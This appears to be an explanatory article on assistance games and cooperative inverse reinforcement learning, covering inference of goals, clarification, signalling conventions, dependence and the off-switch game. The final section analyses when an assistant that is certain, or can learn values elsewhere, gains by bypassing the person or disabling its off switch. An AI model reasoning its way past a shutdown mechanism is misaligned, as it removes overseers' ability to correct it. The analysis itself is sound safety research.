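# Two-player cooperative games between a person and an AI assistant: roles, incentives and the risk of dependence

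## Assistance as a game between two players

An assistance game is a mathematical model of help. It has two players, a person and an AI assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that the person knows and the assistant does not, so the assistant has to help while still working out the goal, mainly from what the person does. Researchers have applied the model to robots, desktop software and, more recently, assistants built on language models. Many of them call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of inferring what someone wants from a record of their behaviour.

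The model is useful because people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The paper proposes leaving the objective unwritten and making the assistant's reward the same as the person's actual reward, which the assistant is unsure of at first.

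### The parts of the game

The table lists the parts of the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, with an example in which the assistant fetches a hot drink without knowing which one the person wants.

| Part | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States, which both players see | s | What is on the kitchen counter |
| The person's actions | a_H | Take down the teapot, answer a question |
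| The assistant's actions | a_R | Bring tea, bring coffee, ask |
| The goal, which only the person sees | θ | Tea or coffee |
| Starting distribution, which both players know | P₀ | Even odds of tea and coffee |
| Transition rule | T | How the counter looks after both have acted |
| Shared reward | R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | +1 for the right drink, −1 for the wrong one, −0.2 for a question |
| Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | γ | How much less a later reward counts (here 1, so no less) |

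The game starts with a first state and a goal drawn at random from P₀. At each step, both players see the current state, act, and receive the reward R, and T then gives the next state. The goal stays the same throughout.

A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The person's policy π_H can use θ. The assistant's policy π_R has to make do with the history of states and actions. Together the two policies determine an average total reward, the joint expected return:

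J(π_H, π_R) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the draw of the goal and any randomness in the transitions and policies. An optimal pair of policies maximizes J.

The definition allows different roles, meaning what each player may do and when. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the players act simultaneously. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person goes first at every step, so the assistant sees the person's latest action before it responds. Because both players receive the same reward, the person benefits from making the goal clear and the assistant benefits from learning it, even though the reward doesn't include teaching or learning as separate aims.

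### Reading the person's actions

The assistant's belief is a probability b(θ) for each goal the person might have. When the person acts, the assistant updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

The assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by how likely the observed action would be under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An action that is equally likely under every goal does not change the assistant's belief.

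The update needs a model of how people act on their goals. A model in which people always take the best action breaks down at the first slip, since the assistant would give probability zero to the true goal. The usual replacement is the noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) person, who chooses better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s with goal θ, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more and more consistently.

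Suppose the person can take down either a teapot or a coffee grinder, and the action that fits their goal has Q = 1 while the other has Q = 0. With β = 1, someone who wants tea takes down the teapot with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. If the assistant starts from even odds and sees the person take down the teapot, it raises its probability that they want tea to 0.73. With β = 2 it raises it to 0.88, and with β = 3 to 0.95.

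A higher assumed β is not always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β in a simulated navigation task in which one player demonstrated a route and the other had to infer the rewards behind it. The inferences were most useful at intermediate values of β. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees, while one that expects perfect behaviour has trouble telling goals apart, because many goals can share the same best route.

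The formula has more basic weaknesses. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), which traces it to work by Luce in 1959, points out that it bases the probability of an action only on the action's true value and ignores the effort of discovering that value. Under this model, a chess player who misses a brilliant sacrifice would seem slightly less interested in winning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that preferences and utility functions cannot capture everything that motivates people.

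That last objection also applies to the game, which assumes that the person has a θ and knows it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that the framework lets an assistant be uncertain about which utility function the person has, but not about whether the person has one. In a milder version of the objection, the goal exists but the person is still discovering it, as with someone who has never tried durian. Researchers have built variants of the game for that case. The objection seems weakest for small, concrete tasks, where it is fairly safe to assume that the person knows which drink they want, and much stronger for questions about how to live.

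### Tea or coffee

Let p be the assistant's probability for the likelier drink. If it fetches that drink straight away, it earns +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If it asks first and the person answers truthfully, it brings the right drink for certain and pays for the question:

1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Asking is better when 2p − 1 is less than 0.8, which means p is below 0.9. If asking reduces the payoff by c instead of 0.2, the threshold is 1 − c/2. When β is 2, one glimpse of the teapot gives p = 0.88, so the assistant should still ask. When β is 3, p is above 0.9 and the assistant should make the tea.

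The value of information is how much better the assistant expects to do once it has the answer to a question, before subtracting any downsides of asking. This is different from how much uncertainty the answer would remove. If any mug will do, asking which one is the person's favourite might remove plenty of uncertainty but wouldn't help the assistant do better.

The answer also depends on what happens after a mistake. If the person can send back the wrong drink and get the right one, with a total loss of 0.3, fetching at once has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.3(1 − p). Even at p = 0.5, this is 0.85, which is higher than the 0.8 from asking, so the assistant should never ask.

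In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built the same reasoning into assistants based on language models. Their system uses a language model to propose and weigh possible readings of a request, simulates the answers a question might bring, and asks only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting now. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically in when to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It often acted without asking when mistakes were easy to correct, as in the calculation above. General-purpose reasoning models were worse at judging when a question was worthwhile, and asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. A language model simulated the people in these tests,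 so the results are better evidence about the decision rule than about how real people respond to being questioned.

### Best responses and equilibria

In the tea-or-coffee calculation, the person's behaviour is fixed. They answer truthfully, and the assistant works out how to act on the answer. A policy that earns the most against a fixed policy of the other player is called a best response.

Holding the person's policy fixed makes the mathematics much simpler. Given a state and a goal, π_H gives the probability of each action the person might take, so the person's actions can be included in the transition rule with everything else the assistant does not control. This leaves a planning problem with one decision-maker and a state (s, θ) in which θ is hidden, which is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call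 this one an assistance POMDP and credit the proof of the equivalence to Shah and colleagues. In a POMDP, the current belief and the visible part of the state together summarize everything in the history that matters for the decision, so the assistant can choose its actions from s and b(θ) without storing the history.

Once the assistant has a policy, though, the person may do better by changing their own. In an equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing theirs alone.

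Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game in which a person does better by not acting as if alone. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. If they act as if alone, they make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. An assistant that expects people to act as if alone concludes that θ is somewhere below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they collect only 1.00, but the assistant takes them to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 from their own items to gain 4.1 from the assistant's. The pair of strategies is therefore not an equilibrium, because the assistant's best response to a person who acts as if alone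 gives that person a reason to act differently.

A shared reward does not guarantee that the players will reach the best equilibrium. Suppose the person can set out a red cup or a blue one before the assistant makes tea or coffee, and the cups are equally good. "Red for tea, blue for coffee" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. It is also an equilibrium for the person to pick cups at random and the assistant to ignore their color, though this is worse for both. The players still have to settle on a convention.

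Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this problem aside by imagining a coordinator who gives both players their policies before the person learns the goal. This also turns the game into a POMDP, but a different one from the POMDP with a fixed person. At each step, the coordinator must choose a rule that specifies the person's action for every goal they might have. With three actions and ten possible goals, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules. Solving this POMDP shows how well the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow the coordinator's plan.

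In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how the two players can learn to coordinate. In their version, the players interact over many rounds, the goal may change between rounds, and each player learns separately. They give efficient algorithms under which the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which is an open question. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which is a strong assumption.

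### Where the model came from

The POMDP with a fixed person predates the game. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state was the goal of the person being helped. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) renamed the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process, and a longer paper by Fern and colleagues in 2014 developed it in full. One of its tests was folder navigation on a desktop computer, where the assistant guessed which folder the person was heading for and offered shortcuts. The method compared favourably with a system that other researchers had hand-built for that purpose. In two game-like tasks with human subjects, it substantially cut the work people had to do.

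In that model the person's policy is given, and it need not be a good one. Finding the assistant's best policy is still hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues proved the problem PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, so no fast general method for solving it is known. In 2016, CIRL instead treated the person as a player who makes their own choices and therefore has reasons to make their goal easier to infer.

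For some years this approach had few practical results. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on an early paper in this line, concludes that such models were too hard to apply to large systems and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022 developers had settled on a cruder method in which no person acts alongside the AI. The work of Laidlaw and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues now makes the retrospective's conclusion about practical use look too pessimistic, though both groups had to approximate heavily.

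The model has also spread to the study of interfaces. In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) describe recommenders, adaptive menus and intelligent assistants as partially observable stochastic games. These are more general than assistance games because each player may see only part of the state and may have its own reward. Gori and colleagues allow for separate rewards because an assistant might reasonably give more weight to the long term than the person does in the moment. They sort the uses of the model by which players' policies the designer already knows. If both are known, the game is a simulator for testing an interface. If only the person's policy is known, solving the game means designing the assistant. If only the assistant's is known, solving it means predicting how people will behave, for instance when typing with autocorrect.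 If neither is known, both players learn at once, and the problem is generally intractable without further simplification.

### The person as a source of ratings

The cruder method that developers settled on is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences. It trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the usual steps. A model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt x, and people mark which of the two they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model r, so that the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

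exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Finally, they train the original model to produce answers that r scores highly. The formula is the noisily rational one with two options and β = 1, so RLHF and assistance games can share the same assumption about how people choose. The difference is that an assistance game treats the person as a player, while RLHF uses the person's choices as training data.

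In RLHF the person judges the assistant's outputs but does not act in the same environment and has no policy for responding to what it does. The reward in training is a prediction of the person's approval. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise this setup on two grounds. First, raters can be fooled, so training can favour answers that only look good. Second, the aim is a single highly rated reply, so the assistant has little reason to stay uncertain or ask questions. For example, asking whether the person wants tea or coffee may well score lower than confidently serving tea. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true θ, whatever the person thinks of the result.

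That advantage depends on someone supplying the starting distribution over goals and the model of how people act on them. An assistant with a poor model of people will draw wrong conclusions from sensible behaviour. RLHF requires much less, which probably explains a good part of its success.

### Overreliance and dependence

An assistant can help a person with every task and still leave them worse off later. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern in which people let the system replace their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to a loss of skill.

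Defining overreliance and dependence by how well the person does helps when comparing games with experiments. Overreliance is accepting the assistant's help when the person would do better without it or by checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations made up by a language model, which they would have caught by checking. Dependence is a lasting state in which the person does worse, or gives up sooner, without the assistant than if they had never had it. Someone whose mental arithmetic has worsened after years of using a calculator is dependent in this sense, even if the calculator was always right and they never overrelied on it.

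Overreliance and dependence also call for different evidence. Researchers can detect overreliance while the assistant is on by comparing what the person accepted with what they should have accepted. To detect dependence, researchers have to switch the assistant off, measure how well the person now does alone (their independent performance), and compare that with the performance of similar people who never had the assistant.

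In the game's notation, independent performance is J(π_H, π₀), where π₀ is the policy of an assistant that never does anything. Help cannot change this value in the basic game, because the person's available actions and their ability to choose a good one stay the same from the first task to the thousandth. If β represents skill, it is constant. A person who has adapted to the assistant might be unprepared if it disappeared, for example because they had set out a cup and were waiting for tea. But they could immediately return to the policy they would have used alone, and it would work as well as before. An assistant that solves this game perfectly therefore takes no account of whether the person can still make tea. To represent dependence, the modeller has to let skill vary and specify how help changes it.

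## A block-building game: the person signals, the assistant interprets

In the basic game the person's skill never changes, so the result depends largely on how well the assistant interprets the person's moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study this with a game small enough to solve by hand. A person and an assistant take turns placing four blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. If the assistant assumes the person acts as if alone, it can end up building the wrong shape whatever the person does. If it assumes the person is trying to signal which shape to build, it builds the right one.

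### The last two blocks

The first two blocks carry no information. The person doesn't mind where the structure stands or which way it faces, so their first block is the same for either shape. The assistant puts the second block on top of it, which also fits both shapes. The person then places one more block and the assistant places the last, each either at the side or on top.

Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, and it doesn't matter who places which. Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong one −1, and both players receive the sum. If the person wants A, the rewards are:

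| | Assistant: side | Assistant: top |
|---|---|---|
| Person: side | 2 | 0 |
| Person: top | 0 | −2 |

If the person wants B, they are:

| | Assistant: side | Assistant: top |
|---|---|---|
| Person: side | 0 | 2 |
| Person: top | 2 | 0 |

Two players who both knew the goal would earn 2 every time.

### What a literal assistant can learn

A literal assistant assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone building A alone has to put the next block at the side. Someone building B alone will place both blocks eventually and can start with either, so the assistant expects each with probability ½. (This is the noisily rational model with β raised so high that the person never makes a mistake and chooses at random only between equally good moves.)

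Let b be the assistant's probability for A before the person moves. After a side placement, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is 0.4/1.2, or 1/3. If p is the new probability of A, the assistant expects a reward of 2p from placing the last block at the side and 2(1 − p) from placing it on top. These are 2/3 and 4/3 here, so it chooses the top and completes B. If the person had put their block on top, the assistant would have been certain that they wanted B, because nobody building A alone does that. It would then have put the last block at the side, which also completes B. A person who wants A therefore gets B, and a reward of 0, whatever they do.

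This happens whenever b is below 1/3, since 2b/(1 + b) is then below ½. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes one who makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the same kind of ceiling appears in any game where all the best moves for one goal are also best moves for another. They call the assistant incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the person's moves cannot correct it. (Whether the person can stop it is a separate question.)

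If A comes up a fifth of the time and the person acts as if alone, the players average 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 with the literal assistant, and no other policy for the assistant would earn more. The person can't gain by changing their policy either, so the two policies form an equilibrium, though not the best one.

### Four levels of reasoning

To find the better equilibrium, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build a chain of imagined players, each responding to the one before. H is the person and R is the assistant. The last column gives each player's behaviour when b = 0.2.

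| Level | Believes the other player is | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Irrelevant | Side for A, either move for B |
| R1 | H0 | Usually top after side, usually side after top |
| H2 | R1 | Side for A, top for B |
| R3 | H2 | Side after either move |

H0 and R1 are the players from the literal calculation, except that R1 now makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it is noisily rational with β = 1. After a side placement, its options are worth 2/3 and 4/3, so it places at the side with probability 1/(1 + e^(2/3)), about 0.34. After a top placement its options are worth 2 and 0, and it places on top with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12. H2 can now work out what to expect from each move:

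| | Person places at side | Person places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Person wants A | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 |
| Person wants B | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

H2 places at the side for A and on top for B. Both moves were equally good for someone building B alone, but now placing on top is best. R3 takes this into account, so it infers from a side placement that the person wants A, whatever its starting belief, and puts the last block at the side. The players earn 2, instead of the 0 they would have earned with the literal assistant.

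*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) brought this kind of play into assistance games. The person is pedagogic, choosing actions partly to inform the assistant. The assistant is pragmatic, a term from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener infers a speaker's meaning from how they chose to say it.

The signaling here depends on R1's mistakes more than one might like. If R1 made none, a person who wanted A would get 0 from either move and a person who wanted B would get 2 from either, so neither would have a reason to signal. At β = 10, the better move is worth only about 0.0025 more, a difference few real people would act on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac find that when b is below 1/3, the person's own β has to grow exponentially with the assistant's for the signal to stay clear.

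A simpler argument leads to the same convention. Someone who wants A can't put a block on top without spoiling the shape, so a block on the side has to mean A. That leaves the top for B, and no other convention earns 2 every time.

The pragmatic policy is also very simple in this game. The assistant always puts the last block at the side, and the person's block decides which shape results. With b = 0.2, the literal assistant completes B whatever the person does.

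### When one round of reasoning is enough

In the block game, the person can signal their goal without reducing the reward. Someone who wants A has to place a block at the side anyway, and someone who wants B loses nothing by choosing the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn this into a general condition. Each goal must have at least one move that H2 would choose only for that goal, and every such move must still let the players earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

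When the condition holds, H2 and R3 are provably an optimal pair, provided neither makes mistakes. They do as well as a pair in which the assistant already knows the goal, which is the best any pair can do. Because the players share the reward, neither could gain by deviating, so the pair is also an equilibrium. A short algorithm checks the condition and returns the meaning of each move. Its running time grows only with the number of goals times the number of moves each player has, whereas solving an assistance game in general means solving a POMDP.

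The condition can fail when there are too few moves. With a third shape and still only two places for a block, one move would have to stand for two goals. The assistant could then narrow down the person's goal but not always identify it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such games to future work.

It can also fail because signalling is costly. Suppose the players lose 0.1 whenever the person lifts a block to the top. A person who wants B and expects an error-free literal assistant gets 2 by placing at the side and 1.9 by placing on top, so they place at the side. So does a person who wants A. The move now means nothing, the assistant goes by its starting belief of 0.2 and builds B, and the average reward is 1.6. Had the players used the top to signal B, they would have averaged 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.92. One round of reasoning misses this, because the literal assistant gives the person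 no reason to pay for a signal. (If lifting cost more than 0.5, signalling would no longer be worth it.)

### Playing well is different from demonstrating

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied games with a learning phase, in which the assistant watches the person, and a later phase in which it acts alone. Many methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the person is an expert who takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They proved that in some of these games, if the assistant responds as well as possible to such an expert, the person does better by behaving differently from the expert.

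The proof extends the paperclips-and-staples example from θ = 0.49 to every value of θ. Counting both players' items, making one of each earns 51 whatever θ is, while making two staples earns 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 and, by the same reasoning, better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. A person who takes the assistant into account therefore makes one of each for about 11% of possible values of θ, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly ½.

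The assistant's best response does not change after this, so the players reach an equilibrium in one round even though signalling slightly reduces the person's payoff. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's condition guarantees success in one round, but players can also achieve this in some games that don't meet the condition.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and teacher behaviour on 500 randomly drawn reward functions in the navigation task where they also varied β. In their example, the expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, while the teacher visits both areas of high reward. The assistant learned the rewards better from teachers than from experts, and earned more reward afterwards.

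The gains can be large when the person rarely makes mistakes. Fisac and colleagues simulated a cooking game in which the assistant must work out which of four recipes the person wants. With few mistakes (β = 5), a pedagogic person and a pragmatic assistant cooked the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% for a person acting as if alone and a literal assistant. With β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because a person who acts almost at random can't teach the assistant much.

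Real people do seem to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) had 59 people steer to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their route. When one approach made it clearer which goal they were heading for, the second group took it 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the first. In another experiment the grid had coloured tiles, and stepping on some colours lost points. People who were showing the task walked over several safe colours and even looped back across them, which did not help them reach the goal. A standard learning algorithm that treated these routes as ordinary attempts to reach the goal still learned more from them than from efficient routes.

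### When the person is not teaching

The pragmatic assistant relies on the person knowing their part. In the block game, someone who wants B and acts as if alone puts their block at the side half the time. The pragmatic assistant takes this to mean A, and the players earn 0. With b = 0.2, the average rewards are:

| | Pragmatic assistant | Literal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Person signals | 2.0 | 1.6 |
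| Person acts as if alone | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four pairs rank in this order, allowing for ties, in every game with a shared reward. The pragmatic assistant is a best response to a person who teaches, so replacing it with the literal one can't help. With a literal assistant, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't. The literal assistant is a best response to a person who doesn't teach, so replacing it with the pragmatic one can't help. Being literal with a person who teaches is therefore a safer mistake than being pragmatic with a person who doesn't.

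How much safer the literal assistant is depends on how many people signal and on the starting belief, b. In the block game with b = 0.2, the pragmatic assistant does better only if more than half of people signal. With b = 0.01, about 98% must signal. Above b = 1/3, the literal assistant also always places the block at the side, so the two do equally well.

Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on the routes people had taken over the coloured tiles. Each assistant had to guess which of eight reward functions the person had in mind. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant.

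Part of the reason seems to be that people teach in different ways, or forget to. Only 70% of the participants told to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate than the literal one in that simulation, so the mix can't be the whole explanation. Real people must also depart from the model in other ways that reduce the pragmatic assistant's accuracy more.

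A model that better predicts what people will do does not necessarily help the assistant infer what they want. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the two models, which fitted the teaching participants far better than either one alone, but the assistant's guesses did not improve. In a small example, they show that one model can make the observed actions four times as likely as another does, yet assign a lower probability to the true goals, 0.125 against 0.148.

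A simulation from the cooking game supports their worry. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that assistants built for cooperative play made the right recipe more than 90% of the time with a person who taught. This fell to about 70% with a person who acted as if alone, and to about 40% if that person also made mistakes. Some of the teaching is subtle enough that a real cook might miss it. If the choice is between soup and a sandwich, for example, the person signals a sandwich by doing nothing for a turn, since someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

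Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in 2026 that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the person does, even if its model of the person is wrong, and so gives the person more control over the outcome. This is true in the block game, where a person who wants A can get it from the pragmatic assistant but, when b is below 1/3, never from the literal one. But the reply measures control rather than average reward, and it includes no new data from people. Control is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a side placement means A. The reply is more convincing if the players will meet again, because a person who gets the wrong shape from a pragmatic assistant can try a different move next time, while no other move would work better with the literal assistant.

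An assistant might also learn what sort of person it is dealing with. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with language models that built block structures from written instructions. The instructions came from two speakers, who sometimes left out a colour or a number. The first did this only when the builder could safely carry it over from the previous step. With the second, carrying it over gave the wrong structure in eight cases out of twelve. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. As in the tea or coffee example, a builder should therefore ask whenever its chance of being right is below 0.75. Once it has learned how the speakers differ, it should question the second about every incomplete instruction and never question the first.

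None of the three models, all released in 2025, came close to this. GPT-5.1 reported less confidence with the unreliable speaker in a version of the task without questions, but it didn't act on that when it could ask, and asked almost no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either speaker, and Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the unreliable speaker only slightly more often than the reliable one. Newer models may do better.

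### Learning a convention by repeated play

So far the players have had to reason their way to a convention before their first move. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who can find one by practice. In each round of their online assistance game, the person sees that round's goal and makes one move, the assistant sees the move and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Over T rounds, they measure the players' performance by assistance regret:

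α × (the most that any fixed pair of policies would have earned) − (what the players did earn)

With α = 1, the players are compared with the best convention in hindsight. An efficient algorithm can't be expected to match that standard, because the number of conventions grows so quickly with the size of the game. The block game has only 16 pairs of policies, but a game with ten goals and ten moves for each player has 10²⁰. The guarantee therefore uses α = 1 − 1/e, the 63% limit mentioned earlier.

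The person works out a good pair of policies from the goals that have come up so far, plays their own half of it, and rarely changes plan. The assistant runs a separate learning routine for each move the person might make, trying out responses and tracking the rewards they earn. It has to adapt quickly when the person changes plan, because the moves take on new meanings. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when both players learn this way, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

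If the players agree on a code in advance, the growth falls to roughly T^(1/2), and halving takes only four times as many rounds. The code matches certain sequences of moves to assistant policies. To change the convention, the person plays the sequence for the new one, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error.

The 63% is a floor for every possible game, and it is low for an easy one. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best convention in the block game earns 1 per round, so the guaranteed average is only about 0.63. The literal assistant already gets 0.9 when A comes up a fifth of the time. With only 16 pairs of policies, the players could also compare them all.

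The assumptions matter more than the percentage. The assistant must see the reward after every round, so in practice the person, or something else, must reliably tell it how well it did. The sequence of goals must also be fixed before play starts. If an opponent could choose each goal after watching the players, no learning method could guarantee good performance. With three goals and two moves for the person, such an opponent can force an average loss of at least 1/6 per round compared with the best fixed pair. The theory also doesn't cover tasks in which one goal lasts for many moves, as in most of the assistance games described so far.

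People who play together a lot develop conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much these add in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other a limited number of hints about their cards. They calculated how often each play should fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human players failed 26 percentage points less often than calculated. The difference was less than 2 points for AI players trained to read hints only literally, and about 22 points for the AI players that relied most on conventions. The human games came from an online community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers, so many of these players started with something like the agreed code instead of discovering it by trial and error.

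## The off-switch game: who decides and who knows what

In the block game, the person could not correct the literal assistant because it misread their moves. An off switch gives a much clearer signal, but it only works if the assistant doesn't disable it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an assistant that shares the person's reward would let the person switch it off. They found that it should when it is unsure what the person wants and the person is good at judging. The answer is more complicated when each player knows something the other doesn't.

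### Acting, switching off or deferring

The assistant has one possible act in mind and moves first. It can:

- act at once, leaving the person no chance to stop it
- switch itself off, which earns 0
- defer, which means announcing the act and waiting while the person either allows it or presses the switch.

The act is worth U to both players. The person knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it.

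Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once earns

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A faultless person allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring earns

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. As in the tea-or-coffee example, the assistant benefits from information, here the person's decision.

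The assistant gains by deferring only if the person's decision depends on U, the value of the act. If the person allowed the act with a fixed probability q, whatever its value, deferring would yield 2q on average. That is never more than the 2 the assistant expects from acting immediately, so it would have no reason to wait.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring earns

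0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

Deferring earns more than 2, the payoff from acting, only while e, the probability that the person is wrong, is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the assistant would be wrong if it acted. More generally, if the act is good with probability p of at least ½, acting earns 20p − 10 and deferring earns 10p − 10e, so deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p. In this example, the assistant defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99% sure that the act is good, it defers only if the person is wrong less than one time in a hundred. If it is completely sure, any chance that the person is wrong is a reason to bypass them.

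Sometimes that is the right outcome. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

A fixed error rate is a crude model, because people are less likely to get a decision wrong when a lot depends on it. A noisily rational person allows the act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βU)), where e is now the mathematical constant. With U at +10 or −10, their error rate is below 0.4 as long as β is above about 0.04, so even a rather unreliable judge is worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the case where the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option is then

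Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of an override)

The slope is how quickly the person's probability of allowing the act rises with U. An override is a decision against what the assistant would have done on its own. The first term is what the assistant gains because overrides are not random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

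Developers can strengthen an assistant's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this can lower the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a version of the game where the assistant gets a noisy hint about the person's preferences. The reward fell because the assistant became worse at picking which acts to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more acts to choose from.

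The game also assumes that the assistant can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could disable the switch and then find out U another way, it would earn 6 by itself, more than it could earn by deferring to anyone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It seems serious because the incentive to defer could disappear as assistants get better at learning from other sources what people want.

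### Preferences the person cannot rank

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that uncertainty is necessary but not enough. They worry that a sensible person can look unreliable if the assistant assumes the person can rank every pair of options.

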